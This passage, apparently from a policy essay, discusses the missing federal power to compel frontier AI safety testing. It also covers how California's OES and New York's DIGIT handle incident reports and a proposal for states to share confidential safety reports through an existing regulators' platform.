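The reply is that no national body has binding power to do this work. Federal agencies can affect AI companies in other ways, such as through export controls, but no federal statute requires developers to submit models for safety testing or have their frameworks reviewed. California's governor criticizes the federal approach as voluntary. A federal tester that needs the company's permission may have excellent scientists and still be unable to insist on seeing a model that worries them. This doesn't show that states would do the work better, but if they stepped aside now, no public body would have a legal right to the documents.

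California's OES and New York's DIGIT can both let companies follow a federal rule on incident reports if it is at least as strict as the state's own. New York would still get a copy of every report, but California's law doesn't require one, so OES could lose its only regular source of information about incidents by accepting a federal rule.

States could also share the work of reading safety reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports between states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The Binghamton researchers could then read reports for several states at once. New York's law lets DIGIT pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include another state. California's list of permitted recipients is narrower and doesn't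 clearly include another state's regulator.
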